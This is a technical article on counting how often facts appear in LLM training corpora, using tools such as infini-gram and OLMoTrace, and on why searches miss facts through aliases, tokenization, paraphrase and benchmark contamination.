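The first step is the hardest because a response of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 possible stretches. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* calculates that looking up each one would take 20 minutes. OLMoTrace instead does one main search from each token of the response. Suppose the model answers "Dante was born in Ravenna" and the training data is the ten-word text. The full answer is not in the suffix array, but it would fall alphabetically between rows 4 and 5, so one of those rows must begin with the longest match. Row 4 has the same first four words, so the match is "Dante was born in". A search from the second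 word finds only "was born in", which OLMoTrace discards because it is part of the longer match. In tests on 98 conversations, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds per response on average.

In this example, OLMoTrace would lead the user to a passage that gives the right birthplace, although the model got it wrong. This depends on luck, however. In a real corpus, thousands of pages may contain "Dante was born in", and the tool shows at most ten of them. The page that states the fact in other words has no chance of appearing unless it happens to share some other phrase with the response. (Copied computer code can also escape the search if someone has renamed its variables.)

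A verbatim match may also come from text unrelated to the subject. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* gives the example of a response about Celine Dion, where the words "has been involved in philanthropy" can match a passage about another person. When the programmer Simon Willison tried OlmoTrace with Olmo 3, the model generated false statements that he had co-founded one AI company and worked at another, and none of the documents OlmoTrace displayed were related to him.

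In the developers' own evaluation, GPT-4o rated the retrieved documents as moderately relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.82 and the first five averaged 1.50. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the documents as the cause of a response or as evidence for it. Estimating which documents influenced an answer requires different methods.

### Choosing among the tools

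| Tool | Result | Unit of matching | Co-occurrence | Cost | Corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | Exact count of occurrences, but sometimes an estimate for AND queries | Tokens | Within 100 tokens by default | Free public service, about 20 milliseconds per count | OLMo 2 with later stages, Dolma 1.7, the Pile, RedPajama, C4, DCLM-baseline |
| infini-gram mini | Exact count of occurrences | Bytes | Only by checking fetched documents | Public service, from under a second to 25 seconds per count | The Pile, DCLM-baseline and, at publication, Common Crawl for January to March 2025 |
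| WIMBD, inverted index | Number of documents | Words | Whole document | An index about twice the size of the text | Ten corpora at publication, including the Pile, C4 and RedPajama |
| WIMBD, counting pass | Exact or hashed counts | Whatever the researcher specifies | Whatever the researcher specifies | A reading of the whole corpus | Any corpus the researcher can download |
| BM25 | Ranked list | Words | Ranks documents with more of the words higher, without counting | Low for a small collection | Any collection |
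| OLMoTrace | Matching stretches and a ranked list | Tokens | None | A few seconds per response | The training data of the OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models it supports |

Infini-gram's service still had no index covering Dolma 3, Olmo 3's training data, among the 13 it listed in mid-2026. Ai2 presumably has one, because OLMoTrace works with Olmo 3, but outsiders can reach it only through the model's responses and cannot query it for counts.

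Researchers could build their own index of the Dolma 3 mix. A suffix array for its 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 41 TB at 7 bytes per token. An FM-index would take roughly 10 TB if Dolma 3 has about as many bytes per token as DCLM-baseline.

Infini-gram mini already lets users search most of OLMo 2's pretraining text by bytes. It has indexed all of DCLM-baseline, which supplies 95% of the tokens in the pretraining mix. The other 5% includes sources that matter for factual questions, such as Wikipedia, so text with no matches in this index may still be in OLMo 2's pretraining data.

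Researchers with many queries, or who need wider windows than the public service allows, can download infini-gram's indexes. The transfer fee is about 9 cents per gigabyte, or roughly $250 for the Pile and over $3,000 for OLMo 2's pretraining mix.

### Capitals, apostrophes and token boundaries

Even a search of the right corpus can give a wrong count. Infini-gram converts the query to tokens and finds only passages with exactly the same tokens, so a search for "a" counts the word, not the letter. "DANTE WAS BORN" in a heading has different tokens from "Dante was born", so a search for one misses the other. Liu, Min and colleagues converted documents in the Pile to lower case before checking them for overlap with test data, so that they would find more matches.

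Apostrophes cause the same trouble. A search for "Dante's birthplace" with a straight apostrophe does not match a page that uses a curly one. A line break in the middle of a phrase also prevents a match. Infini-gram mini has these problems too, because the bytes differ.

Searching by tokens can also miss a phrase because the tokenizer treats its first word differently depending on whether a space comes before it. A search for "Dante", for example, can miss the name where it directly follows a bracket or an opening quotation mark. The simplest remedy is to search for the likely variants separately and add up the counts.

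### A tokenizer different from the model's

Almost all of infini-gram's public indexes use the Llama 2 tokenizer, although Pythia and OLMo 2 have their own tokenizers. This makes little difference to a query in ordinary words, because the service converts it with the right tokenizer, but it matters when a researcher enters a query as token numbers. The phrase "natural language processing" is 5613, 4086, 9068 in Llama 2's tokenizer, and these numbers stand for different text in another tokenizer. A researcher who uses the numbers from Pythia's tokenizer will therefore get a count for the wrong phrase. The public service returns the tokens it searched for, which makes the mistake easy to spot, but the Python package returns only the count.

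The package's users have to tokenize their queries themselves. Its examples turn off the special markers that the tokenizer would otherwise add at the beginning and end of a text. Ordinary documents do not contain these markers, so if one stays in the query, the count will probably be zero.

Some studies need an index that uses the model's own tokens, for instance to find the longest run of a model's output that also occurs in its training text. Liu, Min and colleagues built a second index of the Pile with such tokens to study the output of GPT-Neo and GPT-J.

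### Estimates for frequent names

Infini-gram's count for an AND query is exact only if no term has more than 50,000 matches. When a term exceeds that limit, infini-gram examines a random sample of 50,000 documents that contain it and estimates the total from them. The Python package's documentation gives an example from the Pile's validation set, where the default estimate for "this AND that" is 982,128 and the exact count is 480,107. Raising the limit to 500,000 gives 430,527, about 10% too low.

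For rare facts, the more serious risk is a false zero. Infini-gram's documentation warns that even a query like "birds AND oil" may wrongly return zero. Suppose that 5 million documents contain "Florence", and that a minor poet's name occurs in only ten documents, always close to "Florence". If the engine examines one in a hundred of the documents with "Florence", the chance that it misses all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If it examines 500,000 of them, the highest limit the service allows, the chance is still about 35%. It is safer to search for the poet's name alone, which gives an exact count, and then look for "Florence" in those ten documents. Each result has a field that shows whether the count is approximate.

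Failed requests can also produce false zeros. The service does not guarantee that every query succeeds, and a failed query returns an error message instead of a count. If a script records the missing count as zero, text that is in the corpus may appear to be absent.

### Duplicate documents

Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile and about half of those in RedPajama are duplicates. They compared hashes of the full text, so these figures include only exact copies. Two pages that differ only in the date in their footers would not count as duplicates. The result is unsurprising for the Pile, because its makers deliberately included some sources several times.

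A count of 40 for "Dante was born in Florence" may mean 40 separate pages or one page copied 40 times. If the model trained on all 40 copies, 40 is the right measure of how often the sentence appeared in its training data. But the copies all have the same wording and context, so they show only one way the corpus states the fact. A study that reports both the total count and the number of distinct documents lets readers tell the two cases apart.

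## From a task to a verified document count

The question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" is a poor search query, because it contains neither the answer nor the wording a web page would use. To turn it into a count of documents that state the fact, a researcher can follow these steps:

1. Write the knowledge the task needs as one or more facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
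2. List the names that writers use for the subject and the object.
3. Choose the unit to count, which can be the document, a shorter window or a training sequence.
4. Search for units that contain both the subject and the object.
5. Read a sample of the matches, or have a language model judge them, to find the share that really state the fact.
6. Report the count together with that share and the rule for deciding it.

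### Writing down the fact

In the fact that Dante was born in Florence, the subject is Dante, the relation is place of birth and the object is Florence. The query usually omits the relation because writers express it in too many ways ("born in", "a native of", "the birthplace of"). The relation matters later, when someone reads the matches to decide which ones state the fact.

Some questions need several facts. To answer "Was the author of the *Inferno* born north of Rome?", a model has to know that Dante wrote the *Inferno*, that he was born in Florence and that Florence is north of Rome. Each fact needs its own document count, because the model could have learned them from different pages and could lack any one of them.

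Other questions leave out part of the fact. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) gives an example from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches: "Who won last year's NCAA women's basketball?" The listed answer is South Carolina. That answer depends on the year somebody typed the question, so the researcher has to add the season before looking for pages that state the fact.

The object also has to be specific enough. *CLADE* (2026) compares what a model knows about 1,800 drug and disease facts with what each drug's Wikipedia article contains. Some articles name the exact disease, while others name only a broader family of diseases. When Qwen2.5-7B answered without seeing the articles, its odds of being right were about a quarter as high if the article named only the family as if it named the exact disease. It did about as badly on these facts as on facts the article left out.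 By the same logic, a page saying only that Dante came from Tuscany should not count as stating that he was born in Florence.

### Why single words do not discriminate

The words of a question and its answer nearly always occur in the corpus, so the simpler method of checking for them would reveal little about whether the model had seen the knowledge needed. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared ten benchmarks with samples of up to 60 billion tokens from four open corpora. Every sample contained between about 99.8% and 100% of each benchmark's words.

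Kim and colleagues describe these figures as shares of each benchmark's vocabulary, but the counts reach 5.6 million for one benchmark, so they appear to include every repetition of a word. In a 5% sample of two of the corpora, counting each distinct word once gives 94 to 96%. The missing words make up less than 0.05% of the benchmark text.

Coverage this complete cannot explain why one model scores better than another. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 73.7% and a model of the same size trained on C4 scored 60.8%, although both corpora contained over 99.9% of the words. The corpora differ in how often they use those words, which Kim and colleagues measure with the unigram cross-entropy:

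UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the word w's share of all words in the benchmark, and P(w) is its share of all words in the corpus. The value is lower when the benchmark's words are common in the corpus. For ARC-Easy, it is 11.19 bits with FineWeb-Edu and 11.65 with C4. The study's largest models, trained on three of the corpora, scored better on all ten benchmarks when the value was lower.

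Word frequencies also matter within a single corpus. Kim and colleagues selected the 20% of DCLM's documents that best matched the vocabulary of seven benchmarks. A 1.34-billion-parameter model trained on these documents scored about 4 percentage points higher on those benchmarks than one trained on a random selection.

None of this shows whether a corpus contains a particular fact, because the measure ignores which words occur together. A corpus in which every page had Dante born in Ravenna and dying in Florence could have the same word counts as one that correctly had him born in Florence and dying in Ravenna. A search for a fact therefore has to look for at least the subject and the object together.

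### Names and aliases

The poet Dante may also appear in text as Dante Alighieri or Alighieri, and Florence as Firenze. A search for one name misses pages that use only another. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tested searching for every alias of 1,000 people, places and other entities. They took the aliases from Wikidata, a public database that gives each entity a unique identifier.

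Surprisingly, searches with all the aliases did worse than searches for the main name alone, because some aliases are shared. Those for Buffalo, New York, for example, include "The Queen City" and "City of Light", which are also nicknames for other cities. When the search used all the aliases and ignored capitals, precision fell to 27% as the number of matches grew. A search for the main name with its exact capitals still had a precision of 84%.

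It therefore makes sense to test each alias separately. "Alighieri" is probably safe, while "the Poet" would match thousands of pages about other people. An ambiguous alias may still be useful when combined with another term, since a page that mentions both "the Poet" and "Beatrice" is much more likely to be about Dante.

### Document, window or training sequence

Counting matches across whole documents includes a biography that names Dante in its title and says forty lines later that he was born in Florence. It also includes a long history of Italian literature that discusses Dante in one chapter and a Florentine printer in another. A 100-token window would exclude most of these accidental matches, but it would also miss the biography if the sentences near the mention of Florence refer to Dante only as "he".

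A training sequence is the stretch of tokens a model processes at once. Of the three units, it matches exposure most closely, because a model cannot use a name in one sequence to predict a word in another. If the developer cuts a long biography into several sequences, the poet's name may end up in one and his birthplace in the next.

Many developers also join documents end to end before cutting them up, so a sequence can contain "Dante" from one page and "Florence" from an unrelated one. Gottesman and colleagues avoided this in the models they trained by keeping each sequence, which they call a chunk, within a single document. They also moved any cut that would have split a name. For most other models, counting by sequence requires the exact order of the training data, which is public for Pythia but rarely for others.

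### Checking a sample of the matches

Suppose that 12,000 documents mention both Dante and Florence. The researcher reads 200 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 46 state or support the fact that Dante was born in Florence. The search's estimated precision is therefore 23%, which implies that about 2,800 of the 12,000 documents do so. The 95% confidence interval for the precision is roughly 18 to 29%, so the true number is probably between 2,100 and 3,500. The sample cannot show how many documents the search missed, because it contains only matches.

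Whoever reads the sample needs a rule for which passages count. One reasonable rule is that a person who read only the passage could answer the question. Gu and colleagues give a borderline example. For the question of which main artery takes blood from the heart to the body, their procedure accepted the passage "Arteries begin with the aorta, the large artery leaving the heart," although it does not mention the rest of the body. A stricter rule would reject this passage and produce a lower count, so readers need to know which rule the researcher applied.

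Reading 200 documents for each of a thousand questions would take far too long, so researchers often give this job to a language model. The judge's own errors then affect the count. Let r be the share of matches that the judge accepts, a the share of true statements it accepts, and f the share of coincidental matches it accepts. The actual precision p of the search is

p = (r − f) / (a − f)

If the judge accepts 95% of true statements and 10% of coincidental matches, and accepts 30% of the sample overall, the precision is 0.20/0.85, or about 24%. The correction is modest here but can be very large for rare facts. If only 1% of the matches state the fact, the same judge will accept about 11% of them, and nine in ten of those will be wrong.

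The values of a and f have to be estimated from human labels. For a rough check, people can label a small set of passages that the judge has already labelled, if it includes both accepted and rejected ones. Gottesman and colleagues gave 100 such passages to three graduate students and found that their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did at least about as well as a randomly chosen student.

### Sorting quiz questions by exposure

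Gu and colleagues automated most of these steps for more than 14,000 questions. They used a shuffled release of FineWeb-Edu with 97,230,848 documents to find out which questions a nanochat model could have learned to answer from its pretraining text. The questions came from Natural Questions and SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia.

For each question, BM25 first retrieved the 100 highest-ranked documents. A program then checked whether any of them contained the answer, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. Finally, the language model Qwen3-8B read up to 256 words on either side of each match and decided whether the passage answered the question. A question was labelled *supported* if at least one passage passed and *unsupported* otherwise.

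The judge removed some obvious accidental matches, such as a passage about Icelandic musicians that mentioned Rihanna as a collaborator. The search had found it for a question asking who Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about, to which the answer was Rihanna.

| | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,610 | 10,570 |
| Answer string in at least one of the 100 documents | 73.9% | 78.9% |
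| Supported after the judge's check | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| Closed-book accuracy on supported questions | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Closed-book accuracy on unsupported questions | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The accuracy figures are for the official nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters, and an answer counts as right if it contains one of the accepted strings. In both datasets, the judge's check removed about a tenth of the string-matched questions from the supported count because their matches were only coincidental.

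The share of coincidental *documents* could be much higher, because a question stays in the supported group if a single passage passes. That rule makes the labels sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepted just 2% of coincidental matches, a question with 30 such matches would have a 45% chance of getting the wrong label. Gu and colleagues do not report comparing this judge with human readers.

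### Frequency and accuracy

The number of passages that pass the check can also be used as a document count. Gu and colleagues divided the supported questions into four groups: rare (1 to 5 documents), low (6 to 20), medium (21 to 50) and high (51 or more). Most questions were in the first two groups. In the models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters, closed-book accuracy on the high group was more than double that on the rare group.

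The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such effect. Gu and colleagues suggest that models of this size lack the capacity to memorize the information. That may be true, but these models answered only 0.3 to 0.5% of the supported questions correctly, which leaves almost no room for a difference between groups. Even with SQuAD's own passage in the prompt, they answered correctly only 4 to 9% of the time, compared with about 67% for the 1.9-billion-parameter models. Since they could rarely copy an answer from a passage they were given, their scores are poor evidence of what they had memorized.

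For this reason, giving a model the relevant passage is a useful control. A passage from the corpus raised the official 1.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on supported Natural Questions from 19.6% to 46.8%, and accuracy then depended less on the document count. An irrelevant passage made another model of that size answer slightly worse, so the improvement came from the content rather than the longer prompt.

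The study's eight checkpoints also provide less independent evidence than eight separate models would. Two of the three models with 2.2 billion parameters have identical exact-match scores in every test, so they are probably copies of one model. All three have names that indicate fine-tuning, so some of their correct answers could have come from the fine-tuning data.

### How far to trust the counts and labels

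Because BM25 retrieves only 100 documents per question, no count can exceed 100. A fact stated in 200 documents and one stated in 20,000 could both end up in the high group. The ranking also depends on how the question is worded. For the Dante question, long discussions of the poet's work could take up most of the 100 places and leave a very common fact with a low count. These counts are therefore better for separating rare facts from common ones than for estimating how often a fact appeared in the training data.

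Errors in the counts could bias the comparison in either direction. Undercounting common facts would make the groups look more alike. Accepting passages by mistake would probably have the opposite effect, because a question whose only support is one or two such passages would go into the rare group, and the model would likely get it wrong.

The low accuracy on unsupported questions, which Gu and colleagues present as a check on the labels, is encouraging but consistent with a fair number of mislabelled questions. If the model can answer 10% of the questions whose supporting documents the search missed, then an accuracy of 0.8% on the unsupported Natural Questions is consistent with up to 8% of them being mislabelled, and 1.5% on SQuAD with up to 15%.

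The check is also partly circular because both the corpus search and the scoring of the model's answer look for an accepted string. If the dataset gives the answer in an unusual form, the search is likely to miss pages that state the fact, and the scoring is likely to reject a correct answer.

Unsupported questions may also be inherently harder. To compare the two groups fairly, Gu and colleagues gave the models SQuAD's own passage for every question, so that the answer was always available. The official 1.9-billion-parameter model still scored lower on the unsupported questions (55.4%) than on the supported ones (67.2%). They take this as a sign that knowledge from pretraining helps a model even when it has the passage.

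When a second language model judged whether each answer was correct in substance, the tested model scored 68.8% on unsupported questions and 73.6% on supported ones, so the gap shrank from about 12 points to 5. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from answers that are hard to reproduce word for word. The remaining 5 points could reflect either prior knowledge or difficulty. A fairer comparison would match supported and unsupported questions by answer length and type.

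### Finding an entity under other names

Gu and colleagues searched for the answer as a string, so their search would miss a page that refers to it only by another name or a pronoun. To address this, Gottesman and colleagues identified the entities in a corpus before searching it. They annotated the whole of English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens, and trained 12 small models on the text without the annotations.

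They illustrate the method with the article on Josh Allen, quarterback of the Buffalo Bills. The article refers to the team as "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team", and also uses "Buffalo" for the city. Three methods together sort this out:

- **Hyperlinks.** The first "Buffalo Bills" links to the team's own article, which gives its Wikidata identifier. Links are very reliable because editors add them by hand, but Wikipedia's guidelines recommend linking only the first mention.
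- **Entity linking.** A program compares the context of a name with descriptions of the entities it could refer to. It assigns a later "Buffalo" to the city with a confidence of 0.98.
- **Coreference resolution.** Another program groups the expressions in a document that refer to the same thing. It puts "the team" in a group with "Buffalo Bills", so "the team" gets the same identifier.

A group sometimes contains names of more than one entity. In that case, the method adds up the confidence scores S(e) for each entity e and converts the totals into shares:

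share(e) = exp(S(e)) / Σ exp(S(e′))

If three mentions in a group point to the team and one to the city, each with a confidence of 1, the team's share is e³/(e³ + e), or 88%. A separate score compares the wording, so that "the hospital" is matched with "John R. Oishei Children's Hospital" rather than with its city. In their tests, Gottesman and colleagues counted a mention found by entity linking or coreference only if its score was at least 0.6.

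They compared this index with four kinds of string search on the 1,000 entities, using Gemini to judge up to 100 chunks per entity from each method. The index found more correct chunks for 66.3 to 80.4% of the entities, depending on which string search it was compared with. Its precision stayed at 97% or above as the number of matches grew. String search had a precision of 27% when it matched aliases and ignored capitalization, and 84% when it matched the exact main name. The 84% is the fairer comparison for most researchers.

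The index's advantage was clearest for moderately common entities. For about 40% of them, it found at least 20 more correct chunks than the best string search. String search was more competitive for very common entities. But when an entity had more than 100 matches under both methods, the comparison measures only precision, because Gemini judged the same number of chunks from each.

The test also provides little evidence about the value of coreference. Gemini was instructed to accept a chunk only if it contained the entity's name or a standard part of it, so a chunk that referred to the entity only as "the team" would normally fail. As expected under this rule, removing coreference from the index hardly changed the results. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that mentions like "the team" are difficult to judge without the earlier text.

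They also checked 112 annotations by hand and found three errors, or 2.7%. One incorrect annotation identified George Kilroy, an outlaw gang member, as a science fiction story. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7 or 8%.

### Counting pairs of entities

A page can mention the right entities without containing the fact that connects them. Entity linking can distinguish Dante from a hotel on Via Dante Alighieri, but a page about Dante's exile from Florence mentions the right poet and the right city without including his birthplace. The 97% precision applies to mentions of a single entity, and the precision for a fact would be lower.

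Pair counts nevertheless relate well to what models know. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model, with 1 billion parameters, on PopQA. Its accuracy tracked the number of chunks that mention both the subject and the answer more closely than the number that mention either one alone, or Wikipedia page views, a common measure of popularity. They found the same pattern for Pythia, OLMo 2 and SmolLM2 models of similar size, even though the counts came only from Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier used entity linking to count such pairs in much larger corpora.

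The model's response to false information is another sign that the counts are meaningful. Gottesman and colleagues put statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the prompt and asked the model to complete the same sentence. The model was more likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training.

A simple count gives every chunk equal weight, although the way a text refers to an entity may matter. Gottesman and colleagues calculated the share of relevant chunks that mentioned both the subject and the answer by an explicit name rather than an alias or a pronoun. For facts in more than 1,000 chunks, this share was noticeably higher when the model answered correctly. The difference was small for facts in 10 to 1,000 chunks. Rarer facts showed no difference because all their relevant chunks used explicit names.

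This is only a correlation, and pages with explicit names may also state facts more plainly. Gottesman and colleagues propose an experiment that replaces the pronouns with names in some of the training text and retrains the model. Until someone does this, it would be sensible to report separately how many of the matching passages name both entities.

The order of training also matters. Each chunk belongs to a known training step, so Gottesman and colleagues could compare checkpoints 20,000 steps apart and count how often a pair had appeared in between. Frequent facts were more likely to change from wrong to right, but also from right to wrong. Among facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in an interval, about 5% changed from right to wrong. A high count therefore does not guarantee that a particular checkpoint will answer correctly.

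### Beyond Wikipedia

The annotations cover only Wikipedia, where hyperlinks identify many entities and most articles concern a single clearly named subject. Ordinary web pages have no such links. Gottesman and colleagues found that entity linking alone worked reasonably well, but they tested it on Wikipedia too, so its accuracy on forum posts or product pages is uncertain.

Computing time is another obstacle. Entity linking and coreference resolution took five days on eight H100 processors for Gottesman and colleagues' corpus, which they estimate is about 0.09% of the size of OLMo 2's training data. At the same rate, processing OLMo 2's data on those processors would take about 15 years.

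A researcher who has a list of questions needs to annotate only the documents likely to be relevant. For a question about Dante, a string search can first collect the documents that contain "Dante" or "Alighieri", and the slower programs can then process only those. This should miss few relevant pages, because coreference resolution can identify "the poet" as Dante only if the same document also contains his name or some other recognizable reference to him.

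## What a count of zero shows

One passage is enough to show that a corpus contains a fact, and anyone can read the passage to check. To show that the corpus lacks the fact, a researcher would have to rule out every passage that might state it, in any wording or language and at any stage of training. When a search finds nothing, there is no passage to check, so the result alone doesn't show whether the fact is missing or the query was poor.

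A search for "Cecco Angiolieri was born in Siena" may return zero even if the corpus gives the poet's birthplace several times in other words. This matters little for Dante, whose birthplace appears on so many pages that even a crude search will find some of them.

### How a search misses a fact

A search can return zero even when the corpus contains the fact, most obviously because a passage words the fact differently from the query. Developers have the same trouble when they scan training data for *benchmarks*, the standard sets of test items they use to score models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searched for runs of eight tokens shared by a benchmark item and a training document, and acknowledges that such a scan will not find paraphrased or translated items.

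An English query also misses facts stated in other languages, such as "Cecco Angiolieri nacque a Siena" ("Cecco Angiolieri was born in Siena"). According to *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus translated into 36 languages, translated test items can escape simple overlap checks and still raise a model's score. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo-7B could recall some facts that were rare in a given non-English language, mainly because of transfer from English. A zero count in one language is therefore poor evidence that the model never learned the fact. Transfer from Italian to English may be weaker than transfer from English, since English supplies most of the training text.

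Pronouns also cause misses, as when a biography refers to Dante only as "he". Tables do too. A long table of poets may have a row with "Angiolieri" and "Siena" hundreds of rows below the heading "Place of birth". A co-occurrence search would find the row, but a judge who reads only the nearby text might reject it.

Sometimes no single document states the fact. One page might say that Cecco came from the same city as Saint Catherine, and another that Catherine was born in Siena. The evidence on whether models combine such passages is mixed. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models fine-tuned on large numbers of documents inferred facts that no single document stated, and could put those facts into words. But *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports that models had difficulty combining facts from their training data, even when related facts were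 next to each other in the text, although they could easily combine facts given in the prompt.

Finally, the passage may be in a later stage of training that the researcher did not search. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning data, but none in the preference data from the stage before. A search of the preference data alone would correctly return zero, even though the finished model had trained on those puzzles.

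The model's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, probably because of the copies. It had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%, in the preference stage, so the size of a gain is a poor guide to whether the data contained the test. (Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.)

### Renamed code

A programmer can rename every variable without changing what a program does, so "for item in cart" may become "for x in basket". Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested how well OLMoTrace handles such renaming. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, so they knew the true source of each fragment. Each longer word that occurred at least three times in a fragment then had a 20% chance of being replaced throughout by a random string.

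They scored each tool by its mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the true source comes first in the results, ½ if it comes second, and so on, or 0 if it is missing. The tool's score is the average over all queries, given as a percentage. Their own tool, HybridSourceTracker, first finds the 100 closest candidates using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts have similar lists. It then ranks those candidates by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment.

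| Length of fragment (tokens) | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 | 67.3% | 99.3% |

Each renamed word breaks a match that would otherwise have continued, so OLMoTrace finds only short pieces that many programs share. Exact matching works better for very short fragments because they rarely contain a renamed word.

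The comparison somewhat favours HybridSourceTracker, because its scores appear to come from tests that applied the renaming only half the time. This is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap, since renaming had little effect on either of the methods HybridSourceTracker combines. OLMoTrace often still found the true source but ranked it lower. A researcher who counts exact matches of a whole function would do worse, because a single changed name reduces the count to zero.

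### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues found the copied logic puzzles while looking mainly for *semantic duplicates*, passages with the same content as a test item in different words. They searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training mixes and all the post-training data for its Instruct model, about 260 GB of text in total. They left out the long-context data.

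1. An embedding model processed every test item and every chunk of training text between 50 and 2,048 tokens long.
2. For each test item, a program selected the 100 chunks with the most similar embeddings from each of five datasets.
3. A Gemini model judged whether each chunk posed the same task as the test item, or one whose solution would also solve it. A stronger model then checked the pairs that the first had accepted.

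Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of 468 competition problems from the website CodeForces. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only the closest match would have missed nearly two thirds of the problems found to have duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether the standard methods for removing test items from training data would catch the duplicates they had confirmed. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the methods together caught 10.9% of those pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. String matching would probably do better on raw text, because Olmo 3's developers had removed many overlapping documents before releasing the data.

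The judge's definition of a duplicate was broad, as a breakdown of 2,350 pairs shows:

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
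| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The largest group has no close parallel in a question about a birthplace, so the 75.9% figure is weak evidence of how often a search for facts goes wrong. The first row is more relevant. Of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs, about 176 were nearly word for word, but the string-matching methods together caught only 125 pairs of any kind. They missed at least 50 passages that a reader would recognize at once as copies.

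Passages that string matching misses can raise a model's score as much as exact copies do. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning test. The model's accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same as after training on exact copies. But rewritten logic puzzles hardly helped, and one combination of changes lowered the score.

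The search found no duplicates of MuSR itself, and the paper later says the test has none in the Olmo 3 corpus. That claim is reasonable for the post-training data, which the search covered in full, but too strong for the pretraining data, of which the search covered only 1%. The overstatement matters little for the fine-tuning experiments, because any earlier exposure would have equally affected the models they compare.

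### Text that no n-gram test counts as training data

Many studies count a text as a *member* of a model's training data if it shares at least one n-gram (a run of n tokens) with a training document, and as a non-member otherwise. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this definition in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting text from the training data and retraining the model.

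They first trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the 151,598 cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. They deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred and trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

The new model still completed, word for word, about 40% of the sequences deleted from its training data. Liu and colleagues checked a few of these at random and found near-duplicates of each that the filter had missed. An exact search of the training data would have returned zero for every completed sequence, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model had composed the text itself.

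In a stricter version, they deleted every 50-token stretch that shared at least 5 consecutive tokens with a target. The new model completed only about 1% of the sequences, and many of these were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that text.

They also showed that someone could evade the test deliberately. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 corrupted copies of a recent text, for example with every second token replaced at random. No copy contained two consecutive tokens of the original, yet even a model with half a billion parameters could then reproduce the original text. Ordinary web pages are not corrupted in this way, but poor transcriptions and partial quotations have a similar but milder effect.

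*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes counting a sequence as a member of the training data if the data contains a sequence of the same length within a set distance of it, such as a few changed tokens. This would catch many near-duplicates, but not "Siena was the birthplace of Cecco Angiolieri", which has the same content as the original query in a different order. A looser measure based on meaning would be hard to design because it could confuse memorization with generalization.

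For a search for facts, this is another reason to query a rare name such as "Angiolieri" on its own and read the results.

### The arithmetic of a zero

Suppose that k passages in the corpus state the fact. If a researcher searches a random fraction f of the corpus and recognizes every such passage in it, the probability of missing all of them is

P(zero) = (1 − f)ᵏ

If a corpus contains 10 matching passages, a 1% sample has a 90% chance of missing all of them, as in the infini-gram example. That chance falls to 37% with 100 passages and 5% with 300. The MuSR result is therefore compatible with a few hundred duplicates in Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

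Searching the whole corpus removes the sampling problem, but the search may still overlook passages. Let r be its recall, the probability that it finds any given statement of the fact. If it finds or misses each one independently, then

P(zero) = (1 − r)ᵏ

A researcher who initially gives the fact a probability p of being in the corpus can update it with Bayes' rule:

P(present after a zero) = p(1 − r)ᵏ / (p(1 − r)ᵏ + 1 − p)

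The table assumes a recall of 0.3 and an initial probability of 50%.

| Passages, if the fact is present | Probability of a zero | Probability that the fact is present after a zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 41% |
| 2 | 49% | 33% |
| 5 | 17% | 14% |
| 10 | 3% | 3% |

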